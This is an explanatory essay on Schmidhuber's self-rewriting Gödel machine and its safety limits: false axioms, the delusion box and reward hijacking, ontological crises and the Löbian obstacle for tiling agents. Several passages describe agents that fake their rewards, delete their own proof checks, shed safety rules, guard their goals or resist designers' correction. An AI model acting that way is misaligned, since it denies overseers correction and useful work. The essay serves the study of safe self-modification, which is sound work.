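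Suppose the language has only two instructions. A technique three instructions long has a probability of 1/8, so it gets 1 step in phase 3, 64 in phase 9 and 128 in phase 10. If it needs 100 steps to write its proof, it succeeds in phase 10. Not counting the clearing, phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, so the first 10 phases take at most 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 steps.

In general, a technique w that needs f steps succeeds after a number of steps proportional to f/P(w). Since P(w) is fixed for a given technique, the search is at most a constant factor slower than running the right technique directly. Computer scientists call this asymptotically optimal, but the constant can be enormous. With 20 instructions to choose from, a technique only 10 instructions long has a probability of about one in ten trillion.

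Two earlier designs by Marcus Hutter also searched for proofs in an asymptotically optimal way, but their proof searchers could never change. Schmidhuber puts their typical slowdown at far more than a factor of 10^1000. In a Gödel machine, the proof searcher is part of the software the machine may rewrite. The machine can replace it with a faster one after proving that the change is useful, but it has to find that first proof with the slow searcher.

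If the searcher survives a rewrite, Schmidhuber suggests that it spend half its time on techniques that begin with the last successful one and the other half on new ones. This may save a lot of time if the new problem resembles the old one, and little is lost if it doesn't.

### The target theorem and the switch

A proof leads to a rewrite only if it ends in a target theorem, which has this form:

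u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of storage that starts at 0. Setting it to 1 commits the machine to running *switchprog*. The expression s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) stands for the machine's state at step t₁ with the switchbit set to 1 and everything else unchanged, so the two sides of the formula differ only in the value of the switchbit. A target theorem is the statement that running *switchprog* at step t₁ has higher utility, under the present utility function u, than continuing with the present software.

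The step t₁ lies in the future because checking takes time. Suppose t₁ is step 5,000,000, and a proof technique proves a target theorem about it and calls check() at step 4,999,000. check() first tests whether it can set the switchbit before t₁. If so, it sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to *switchprog*. Otherwise it leaves the bit at 0 and the search continues. No other instruction can set the switchbit or start *switchprog*.

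The rewriting program, *switchprog*, may then replace almost any part of the machine, including the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms, the utility function and even the code for check(). *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), the journal version of the paper, excludes only parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the inputs.

Designers can relax the target theorem by replacing > with ≥. The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. It may therefore accept neutral changes that the strict theorem rules out, such as halving every score in its utility function. One reason to prefer the strict form is that if an axiom is false, each additional rewrite is another chance for that error to do damage.

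### The Global Optimality Theorem

A machine that accepts the first rewrite it can justify could settle for a small improvement and miss a much larger one. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to rule this out. It assumes that the designers can state the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine runs a *switchprog* because it has proved a target theorem, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another *switchprog* later.

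The proof is short. If the switchbit stays at 0, the present software, including the proof searcher, keeps running. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore already includes the benefit of every rewrite the searcher would find later. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine should not have been able to prove it.

Suppose a machine will earn 100 over the rest of its life if it never changes. It finds a rewrite, A, that would raise this to 120 but delete the proof searcher. If it instead kept searching for another week, it would find a rewrite, B, and earn 200 in all. The right-hand side of the target theorem for A is therefore 200, and since 120 is not greater than 200, the machine should reject A. If a version of A left the searcher running, the machine would still find B and would earn slightly more during that week, so the total might be 201,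 and it could install that version immediately.

The optimality is relative to what the searcher would find. A program that would earn 1,000 doesn't affect the comparison if the axioms are too weak to prove its value, or if the search would take longer than the machine's life. The theorem applies to whichever initial proof searcher the designers choose, so two machines with the same goal and axioms could make different rewrites, and both rewrites would be "globally optimal" in Schmidhuber's sense.

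The time spent planning also matters. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, and even a perfect plan would be worthless after the shops close. A proof that it should leave immediately can be simple, and the agent can decide on the details of the route later.

The target theorem requires only that switching now be better than carrying on. A modest rewrite that keeps the search going can meet this condition even if much better rewrites come later. A summary in Alignment Forum's *Gödel Machine* overstates the requirement by adding that the machine must prove that "no other re-write can be proved to be more useful" in a reasonable time.

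The proof also has a gap. It assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false, and from a false axiom the machine might prove a target theorem that is not true. The axioms therefore have to be sound. Zhang and colleagues extend the theorem to their own class of self-modifying programs, and they also treat consistency as if it guaranteed that the comparison is true.

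### A faster subroutine

As an example of an easy proof, Schmidhuber considers a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If the machine has a billion steps left and the old subroutine would use 100 million of them, the new version would use 50 million. Installing it takes 1,000 steps, so the rewrite saves 49,999,000.

The machine can use the hardware and initial-state axioms to prove that the old and new subroutines always return the same results. It then has to prove that the extra time will raise its expected reward, perhaps because the problem solver can use it. It only has to show which side of the target theorem has the higher utility, without calculating either value. If the extra time had no value and installation used no resources, the relaxed theorem could still hold, but not the strict one.

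This rewrite leaves the original goal in place. The heating controller's Fahrenheit rewrite would have failed at the first stage because its results differ from the old code's.

A rewrite that replaces the whole problem solver can be just as easy to justify. One of Hutter's designs, AIXI(t,l), goes through a very long set-up phase before it acts. Suppose a Gödel machine starts with AIXI(t,l) as its problem solver in a world where the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing the lever.

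### A bogus utility function

Readers asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could install a "bogus" utility function that predicts large rewards without basis. He answered that it cannot, because it must first prove that the change is useful according to its present utility function.

Suppose the chess agent is a Gödel machine with 1,000 moves left, and its utility is the sum of its chess rewards. As before, good play earns 0.5 a move and the careless play that follows the rewrite earns 0.1. The switch would be worth 1,000 under the bogus function, which scores every move at 1. But the target theorem uses only the present function, under which switching is worth about 100 and carrying on is worth 500. The theorem would require 100 to be greater than 500, so the agent cannot prove it from sound axioms.

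Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent judges a rewrite in the same way, though without having to prove anything.

### A cheaper utility function

Schmidhuber's list of possible self-improvements does, however, include replacing the utility function and the target theorem, provided that the new ones are provably better according to the old ones. He gives no example, but one is easy to construct.

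Suppose the heating controller scores each plan for the night by simulating every room's temperature minute by minute. Each simulation takes a minute, and the controller has ten minutes, so it can compare only 10 plans. It then finds a simpler function that uses just the outdoor temperature and the boiler's starting time. This function takes a second per plan, so the controller could compare 600. From its axioms about the house, it proves that the plans it would choose with the simpler function average 7.4 a night by the *old* function, while its present choices average 6.9. With 1,000 nights left, the total score is 7,400 if it switches and 6,900 if it carries on, provided the search would find nothing better in the meantime. The controller has proved a target theorem, so it installs the new function.

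If the two functions always ranked plans in the same order, only the wording of the original goal would change, but the target theorem does not require this. Suppose that on one night in 100 the new function gives the highest score to a plan that the old one scores at only 2, and that the average on the other nights is 7.4. The overall average is 0.99 × 7.4 + 0.01 × 2 = 7.35, which is still more than 6.9, so the controller would accept the change. On those rare nights it would leave the bedrooms cold, and it would have no reason to regard this as a mistake because it would now judge its plans by the new function.

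The same rule permits a system to adopt the taste for revenge that Omohundro describes. If the system could prove that displaying this taste would reduce its expected loss, it would have a target theorem and could add a term for revenge to its goal. The proof guarantees that the change is worthwhile by the old goal at the time of the switch, but the system then makes later decisions by the new goal.

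### Why later rewrites are part of the first proof

The controller will then judge its next rewrite by the new utility function, and a rewrite that looks good by that function might be terrible by the original one. Schmidhuber's readers asked him what prevents later changes from being destructive. He replied that the design has "fully taken care of" this, because the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful for all the future changes it leads to.

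The left-hand side of the target theorem covers the machine's whole remaining life. Suppose the simpler function would earn the controller 7.4 a night for 100 nights, then lead it to approve a rewrite that reduces the score to 3 a night for the remaining 900. Measured by the present function, the total would be 100 × 7.4 + 900 × 3 = 3,440, which is less than the 6,900 the controller would get by carrying on unchanged. The target theorem would therefore be false, so the controller should never install the simpler function.

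A designer who wants a machine to improve its own learning might add a component that improves the learning algorithm, then another that improves the first component, and so on without end. Each of these "meta-levels" would seem to need its own justification. Schmidhuber concludes that they collapse into one in a Gödel machine, because a single proof must account for everything that follows from a rewrite, including its effects on how the machine makes further rewrites. In a lecture published in text form by Serious Science as *Gödel Machine*, he calls this the main point of the self-referential design.

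His wording is a little stronger than the formula supports. The target theorem concerns the expected total, so it does not imply that every later change will be good by the original utility function. A rewrite could lead to a harmful change later and still be acceptable if the gains outweighed the harm. If a rewrite changes the proof searcher, the proof also has to account for the rewrites that the new searcher will approve, and a reasoner has difficulty proving that its successor's reasoning is reliable.

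Even so, the requirement is stricter than judging each change by the utility function in force at the time. Before adopting its programmers' wishes, a Gödel machine in the place of Miller and colleagues' paperclip machine would have to count all the paperclips it would lose in later years by doing so. It could still adopt them, because it would make no paperclips if the programmers switched it off.

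### What remains fixed

The proof requirement is part of the software, so the machine can change it too. Schmidhuber allows the machine to alter its axioms if it can prove from the old ones that the change is useful. For instance, it might add a theorem it has already proved, so that later proofs can start from there. He expects that the machine will often speed up parts of the proof searcher or reorder its search without giving up proofs altogether.

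In some worlds, a Gödel machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, and its proof searcher only slows it down. The machine may then delete the searcher along with most of its other software. Schmidhuber (2007) notes that rewrites can be globally optimal even when they destroy the proof searcher. After such a rewrite, nothing remains to check further changes.

Zhang and colleagues argue that no safety rule can be permanent if it is stored inside a program that can rewrite itself completely. They prove that some series of rewrites can reach every part of such a program's code. A rule that relies on the program's own evaluator is no safer than the evaluator, which is also code. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it does not show that a Gödel machine would ever remove a given rule. It still implies that designers who want an unconditional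 rule have to enforce it from outside the program, for example with hardware that the program cannot write to. Schmidhuber's design has no such protection for the goal, and it requires proof only until the machine proves that it would do better without that requirement.

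## What the proof does not protect: false axioms, reward signals and wrong goals

A Gödel machine can stop doing what its designers wanted even if it never drops its proof requirement and never makes a mistake in logic. The designers wrote its axioms and utility function, and either may be wrong.

### A false assumption about two bits

Schmidhuber's sample reward axiom concerns bits 17 and 18 of the machine's storage. He assumes that only inputs from outside can change these bits, and the axiom adds 3 to the total reward at every step where they read 11:

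R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3 if bits 17 and 18 read 11 at step t₂

Here R(t₁, t₂) is the total reward from step t₁ to step t₂. The formula doesn't mention where the 11 came from.

Suppose a user sends 11 (binary for 3) after good work, so that the bits read 11 at one step in ten. With a million steps left, good work will earn 3 × 100,000 = 300,000. But suppose the assumption is false and an ordinary instruction can write to these bits. If the hardware axioms describe that instruction correctly, the machine can prove that a rewrite that stores 11 there and leaves it will earn almost 3,000,000. That gives it a target theorem, so it switches to the rewrite and no longer has any reason to do good work.

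Whether the axiom or the goal is at fault depends on what R stands for, though the machine behaves the same way in both cases. If R is the total reward the user gives, the axiom is false, and so is the target theorem, because the user gives nothing after the rewrite. If R is whatever the formula counts, the axiom is true by definition and the designers have chosen a bad goal.

The false assumption could also be one of the axioms. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can modify it. Suppose a hardware axiom states that bits 17 and 18 keep their values until the machine requests an input, but an electrical fault changes them from 01 to 11. Because the machine has requested no input, it can prove that the bits are still 01 at step 500. It then reads the bits with the instruction state2theorem,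 which adds the contradictory theorem that they are 11 at step 500.

If an observation contradicts the machine's axioms, the machine can prove any target theorem. Such a proof takes only a few lines, so the proof searcher could find it early, and the rewrite it justifies could be almost any short program. The Global Optimality Theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes only that the axioms are consistent by themselves. To prevent this failure, the axioms would have to be consistent with every observation the machine will ever make, and designers cannot check that in advance.

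The machine might not repair the false axiom either, because it would have to justify the repair with a proof from its current axioms, including the false one. Hibbard doubts that anyone can rule out such errors in a physical machine. He argues that nobody can prove a limit on what the machine will do, because our knowledge of the laws of physics is not settled.

### Consistent axioms that prove falsehoods

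Axioms can also be false without ever contradicting an observation. The standard example in logic starts with a set of true axioms, T, that includes basic arithmetic. Gödel showed in 1931 that if such a set is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the statement "T is inconsistent" to T therefore creates no contradiction, because a contradiction would mean that T could disprove the statement and so prove its own consistency. The enlarged set is consistent, but the added statement is false because T is consistent too.

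No amount of checking would expose the error. The enlarged set implies that one of the infinitely many proofs from T ends in a contradiction, but not which one, so someone who checked a billion proofs and found no contradiction would not have refuted that claim.

A machine could act on this falsehood. Suppose it has these axioms, runs forever, and will receive a reward of 1,000 if it ever finds a contradiction in T. Its other work would bring a total reward of 500. It can prove that a search through all the proofs from T will eventually succeed, so it can justify a rewrite that abandons its other work to search. The search never succeeds, and the machine receives no reward.

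A fixed last step would prevent this mistake, because the axioms do not imply that the search will succeed by any given step. But an ordinary false axiom, such as one about the reward bits, can mislead a machine with any lifespan. The machine is safe from such errors only if every provable target theorem is true, though its other theorems can be false.

Adding more axioms does not solve the problem. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that approve a rewrite only after proving it safe. They warn that a reasoning system that is too powerful can be inconsistent and lead to obviously bad rewrites, while one that is too weak cannot approve even obviously good ones.

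### The delusion box

Even if all its axioms are true, a Gödel machine may have a goal that it can satisfy without doing the work its designers want. Schmidhuber calls environments uninteresting if a machine gets the most reward in them by "becoming dumb", but such environments may be common. Ring and Orseau (2011) argue in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that any agent in the real world will probably have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including the information that reaches its sensors.

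They represent this control with an imaginary device called the delusion box. Every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and a small program for the box, and that program can replace the observation with any other. The box leaves observations unaltered until the agent changes the program. If a heating controller earned reward when the hall thermometer read 20 degrees, its delusion box might be a lamp close enough to warm the thermometer.

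Ring and Orseau first consider a reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is the reward in its latest observation, between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of a delusion box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using one. If it tries to use a box, it can expect at least P, because it gets a reward of 1 at every step if the box exists. If it doesn't try, it can expect at most Pr + (1 − P), even if its reward is perfect whenever there is no box. Trying is therefore better once

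P > 1/(2 − r)

The agent will use the box once P exceeds 67% if r is 0.5, or 91% if r is 0.9. As the agent explores, P can get as close to 100% as necessary, so rewarding it well for honest work only delays its use of the box.

Ring and Orseau also consider three agents with other goals.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High rewards in its observations | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
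| Goal-seeking | Observations that indicate success, the sooner the better | Yes, if faking success is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Not consistently, because the box teaches it too little |

The goal-seeking agent can be especially prone to using the box because the value of success halves with every step it waits. If faking success takes 3 steps and real success takes 10, using the box is better once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. The knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids the box, but Hibbard objects that its goal is too specialized to help designers who want a machine to do something other than learn.

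Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full proofs. Other researchers have accepted the conclusion for Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement-learning agent with unlimited computing power. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* starts from the premise that AIXI eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking" and so cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks.

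In a footnote, Ring and Orseau remark that the Gödel machine's design would not prevent an agent from using the box. They don't explain why. One reason is that programming the box is an ordinary output, so the problem solver may be able to do it without any rewrite. If a rewrite is necessary, the machine can justify it, because the utility function counts only reward inputs. For example, with 1,000 steps left and an average reward of 0.5 per step for honest work, carrying on would yield a total reward of 500 and using the box would yield about 1,000, so the target theorem is true.

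### An intact function and a lost purpose

A machine that uses the delusion box doesn't need to change its utility function. The function still gives higher scores to higher rewards, but the rewards no longer depend on whether the machine does its work. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about realistic agents does not rule this out.

The machine may even have a stronger reason to protect its function. In a second model, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They consider a case with only one alternative program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the delusion box report a reward of 0. A reinforcement-learning agent with the box then gets a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its original program survives. Its best behaviour is therefore that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its program unchanged, so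 its goal is preserved but the designers get nothing from it.

LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, named after Ring and Orseau's simpleton, is a related thought experiment in which an agent can get an extremely high reward if it makes itself unable to take any further actions except a default one. A utility maximizer would accept, but if it is mistaken about the offer, it ends up with very little and can't do anything about it. A false axiom could put a Gödel machine in this position. Suppose it proves that a lever will give reward forever, so it deletes its proof searcher and all its other software except the code for pressing the lever. If the lever stops giving reward after a week, the machine has no software left to find another source.

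### Utility over a learned model of the world

Hibbard proposed removing the incentive for self-delusion by changing what the utility function scores. The agent infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard compares this to thinking about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he infers that they are resting in the kitchen. Because he cares about how they are, he has a reason to avoid anything that would stop him from knowing.

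In symbols, the utility of a history h of actions and observations is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here q is the model that best explains the history, with a preference for short models, and z is one possible sequence of the model's internal states. The agent scores each sequence z with u_q, multiplies the score by the probability of z and adds up the results. For the heating controller, z would include the temperatures in the bedrooms. Switching on the lamp would raise the thermometer reading without raising the controller's utility, because its model would show that the bedrooms were still cold.

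In one of Hibbard's two small examples, the world contains a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the variable, and it can overwrite its own observations. If it keeps watching the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average score is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages only 0.5, so it keeps watching. An agent that scored its predictions against its observations could overwrite each observation to match its prediction and score 1 every time.

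Hibbard acknowledges that these examples don't prove that every agent of this kind avoids deluding itself. Both worlds contain some randomness, which gives the agent a reason to keep observing. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observations, so its utility function would give it no reason to keep its senses intact.

The designers also have to describe what they value before the agent has learned its model. They might write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", but the agent then has to find parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. If it finds none, it fails or keeps learning in case something matches later. An inaccurate model can also be dangerous. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots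 himself while trying to dry his hair.

### When the world model changes

An agent that learns may eventually replace its model with a better one, which may not contain the things its goal refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. His first example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer calculate its utility.

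An agent whose utility depends only on its observations avoids this problem, because its possible observations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds that solution unsatisfactory, since designers care about the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. Such an agent also has a reason to use a delusion box. Giving it a goal about the world removes that reason, but the agent then has to reinterpret the goal whenever its model changes.

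De Blanc suggests translating the goal automatically. His method searches for a map from the new model's states to the old model's, and another back, so that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. It tests a pair of maps by translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there, translating the result back and comparing it with a direct prediction. It also checks that the two models predict similar observations. The utility of a new state is then the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the old states it corresponds to.

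He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five cells. A simple search for good maps, run ten times from random starting points, gave this best result:

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
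| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation works well for the goal that de Blanc chose, because the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal. Cell 4 is correct if the designers wanted the agent to stand next to the right end, but cell 3 is correct if they wanted it two steps from the left end. Both descriptions fitted the same cell in the old corridor, so the old utility function does not determine which was the original goal.

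De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. A Gödel machine has a further difficulty, because it needs axioms that connect the old terms with the new ones to justify a translated goal by its old one. If the designers didn't foresee the new model, they probably didn't supply those axioms. If they supplied the wrong ones, the machine could prove that a bad translation is an improvement.

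### A goal that was wrong from the start

Sometimes the utility function fails to express what the designers want even before the machine changes anything. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The designers hope this will make it explore, but it will soon discover that driving in circles earns just as much reward.

The Global Optimality Theorem applies to this goal as to any other. If the robot were a Gödel machine, the rewrites it proved useful might make it circle faster or save power on the turns. Like the realistic chess agent, it would have a reason to resist correction, and it might prove that a rewrite making it ignore its designers is useful. Everitt and colleagues concede that safe self-modification is "of little consolation" if the original utility function is bad.

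### Unreliable hardware

Hardware can also fail while a machine is checking a proof or installing a rewrite. Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware makes errors and suggests a probabilistic Gödel machine that may be more realistic. Its axioms describe what each operation will probably do, and its proof verifier has to treat every theorem as uncertain.

This version can avoid the contradiction about the two storage bits. If the axiom gives the bits a 99.9999% chance of keeping their values, a sudden change is very unlikely but doesn't contradict the axiom. Schmidhuber points out that any prediction with a probability below 1 can fail without making the axioms inconsistent.

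Small risks still add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of being safe, and the rewrites are independent, the chance that n of them are all safe is 0.999ⁿ. This is about 90% for 100 rewrites, 37% for 1,000 and 0.005% for 10,000. For a 99% chance that 1,000 rewrites are all safe, each one would need about a 99.999% chance of being safe.

Repeating each check can reduce errors caused by random faults. Suppose a fault makes the machine approve a bad rewrite once in 1,000 checks. Two independent checks would both fail only once in a million, so the machine would have a 99.9% chance of rejecting 1,000 bad rewrites in a row. But repetition does not protect the machine from a false axiom, because every check would rely on the same axiom.

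Real rewrites are unlikely to be independent. If a single false axiom is the only possible cause of error and has a 0.1% chance of being present, the chance that all 1,000 rewrites are safe is at least 99.9%. But a fault that damages the proof checker makes every later rewrite less safe, which the 0.999ⁿ calculation leaves out.

A probabilistic Gödel machine could account for the risk of a fault when it calculates expected utility, but this would not necessarily keep the risk low. Suppose each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of raising the machine's future utility by 0.2% and a 0.1% chance of reducing it to zero. Each rewrite multiplies expected utility by 0.999 × 1.002, or about 1.001, so the machine can justify it. After 1,000 such rewrites, expected utility is about 2.7 times its starting value, but there is a 63% chance that utility has fallen to zero and a 37% chance that it has risen 7.4-fold.

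Each of these rewrites is an improvement by the machine's utility function, even though the machine will probably lose everything. Designers who find that unacceptable have to write risk aversion into the goal, for example with the worst-case utility that Schmidhuber permits, or limit the total risk separately. Some statistical gates limit it by sharing one error budget across all their tests.

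## Proving that a rewritten reasoner can be trusted: the Löbian obstacle

If a machine's axioms are true, it can make any number of proved rewrites without adding risk, whereas every rewrite approved by testing adds some. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this reason for preferring proofs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post announcing a draft paper. He thought tests were unsuitable for changes to code that affects how a machine represents or interprets its goals, because a mistake there could be catastrophic.

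The draft, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, is about machines that can also rewrite their own reasoning. If a machine replaces its proof searcher, it has to prove that the new searcher's conclusions will be reliable. A theorem of logic makes this difficult even when the new searcher uses the same axioms as the old one.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a program can list, and let φ be any statement. The formula □φ means "there is a proof of φ from T". A program can encode proofs as numbers and check them by calculation, so □φ is a statement about numbers, and T can prove statements that contain it.

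T should apparently be able to prove □φ → φ, which means that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. In 1955, the mathematician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this only if it can also prove φ itself. With ⊢ for "proves", the theorem is:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Anyone who has a proof of a statement φ can use φ, so the difficulty concerns proofs that nobody has found yet. Suppose φ is "The boiler never overheats" and T cannot prove it. Then T also cannot prove that if φ has a proof in T, the boiler never overheats.

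If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that T cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as a quine does. L says "If T proves this sentence, then φ."

| Step | What T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | This is what L means |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → φ) | T proves step 1, so a proof of L gives a proof of what follows from L |
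| 3 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Proofs of an implication and its premise give a proof of its conclusion |
| 4 | □L → □□L | If L has a proof, T can check that proof |
| 5 | □L → □φ | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □L → φ | Step 5 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 7 | L | Step 6 is what L says |
| 8 | □L | T has just proved L |
| 9 | φ | Steps 6 and 8 |

Only step 6 uses the assumption that T proves □φ → φ. The designers can't guarantee that T is reliable by adding this formula to T as an axiom for every φ. If they did, the enlarged T could apply the formula to its own proofs and prove every statement, including "The boiler overheats tonight" and its opposite.

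### An agent that cannot approve its own copy

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider an agent that takes an action only after proving from its axioms, T, that the action will achieve its goal, G. One available action is to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. Before building it, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will achieve G. From the successor's code, it can prove the following about every action b:

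If the successor takes b, then T proves that b achieves G.

But it needs to prove this:

If the successor takes b, then b achieves G.

The missing step is □φ → φ, where φ is "b achieves G". By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this step only if it can already prove that b achieves G, a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle.

To examine all the successor's possible actions in advance, the agent would have to do the successor's thinking itself. A successor that is better at finding good actions will take some that its predecessor did not foresee. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. They call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They call an agent *tiling* if it would approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goal, so that the pattern repeats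 like tiles on a floor.

The successor is exactly as reliable as the agent that would build it, and an outsider who knows that T is sound can see that building it is safe. The obstacle is that the agent cannot prove this from T.

### Three generations

An agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₀ be the weakest axioms with which a heating controller can still do its job. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ is T₁ plus the same kind of axioms about T₁. If T₀ is sound, T₁ and T₂ are sound too.

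Suppose the controller's goal is to keep the pipes from freezing, and the first generation uses T₂.

| Generation | Its axioms | Successor it can approve | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₂ | One that uses T₁ | T₂ states that T₁'s theorems are true |
| 2 | T₁ | One that uses T₀ | T₁ states that T₀'s theorems are true |
| 3 | T₀ | None that can do the job | T₀ cannot prove that its own theorems are true |

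Generation 1 can prove that its successor will take only actions that T₁ proves will keep the pipes from freezing. Since T₂ includes the axiom that T₁'s theorems are true, generation 1 concludes that the pipes will not freeze. Generation 2 reasons the same way about T₀. Generation 3 has no such axiom, so it has to remain as it is.

Designers who want a thousand rewrites could start with T₁₀₀₀, but the machine would still run out of levels. Even a machine that starts with all the numbered theories combined has to give its successor a particular one, perhaps T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, which leaves only a finite number of rewrites.

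Later generations of the controller can also prove fewer theorems, although rewriting was meant to improve it. In a puzzle called the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player eventually wins with any strategy. The usual axioms of arithmetic prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. The general result can be proved by adding an axiom that whatever the usual axioms prove is true. A successor without the added axiom therefore can't prove the general result, even though its predecessor could.

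### An endless sequence of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for axioms that would not weaken in this way. One idea is an endless sequence of theories, U₀, U₁, U₂, …, each with axioms stating that the theorems of the *next* one are true. The first agent uses U₀, its successor uses U₁, and so on.

The simplest version of this is inconsistent. Because the theories all have the same form, U₀ can prove that raising every theory number in a U₀ proof by one gives a U₁ proof. U₀ also includes the claim that U₁'s theorems are true, so it can prove that its own theorems are true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove anything.

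The remedy is to have Uₙ state only that, if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, the theorems of Uₙ₊₁ are true. A machine can check this condition for any given n, and mathematicians expect it to hold every time. But U₀ cannot prove that it holds for *all* n, because that would amount to proving set theory consistent. The renumbering argument therefore fails, and each generation can approve the next without falling below a fixed level of mathematical strength.

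However, U₀ proves a false theorem. Assuming in U₀ that the condition holds for every n leads to a contradiction, by the same renumbering argument. U₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and hence that set theory is inconsistent. These axioms are consistent but unsound, so they could lead a machine to search forever for a contradiction that doesn't exist.

Benja Fallenstein later constructed an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is a weaker guarantee than truth, but it is enough for some goals. Suppose the successor proves that the pipes never freeze, and its axioms let it calculate the pipes' temperature at any step. If the pipes did freeze at some step, the successor could prove that by calculation. Its axioms would then prove both the claim and its opposite, which consistent axioms cannot do.

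This reasoning doesn't work for a claim that something will *eventually* happen, such as "Someone will service the boiler." No calculation about a particular day can refute that claim, so consistent axioms could prove it even if it were false.

### A number that no axiom specifies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other method, called parametric polymorphism after a programming technique, gives every generation the same axioms. It adds a symbol, κ, for a whole number whose value no axiom specifies, and an axiom that if κ is greater than 0, then whatever the axioms prove about κ is true of κ − 1.

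Suppose a heating controller acts only after proving that the pipes will not freeze during the next κ nights. It considers installing a successor tomorrow that follows the same rule, so the successor will act only on a proof that the pipes are safe for κ nights from tomorrow. The new axiom lets the present controller conclude that they are safe for κ − 1 nights from tomorrow. If it can also prove that they are safe tonight, it has proved that they are safe for κ nights and can approve the successor. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and no generation needs weaker axioms than the one before.

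The axioms are consistent because they are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axiom is trivially true. If all the axioms are true when κ is 5, then whatever they prove about κ is true of 5, which is exactly what the new axiom requires when κ is 6. The same argument leads from any number to the next. An outsider can therefore set κ to any number, say 1,000, and conclude that the pipes will be safe for that many nights.

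The controller cannot draw this conclusion itself, because it can prove safety only for κ nights and doesn't know what κ is. It is also unclear what κ would mean in a real machine's beliefs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* claims in its abstract only that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, and concedes that they leave the underlying puzzles partly unsolved.

### The procrastination paradox

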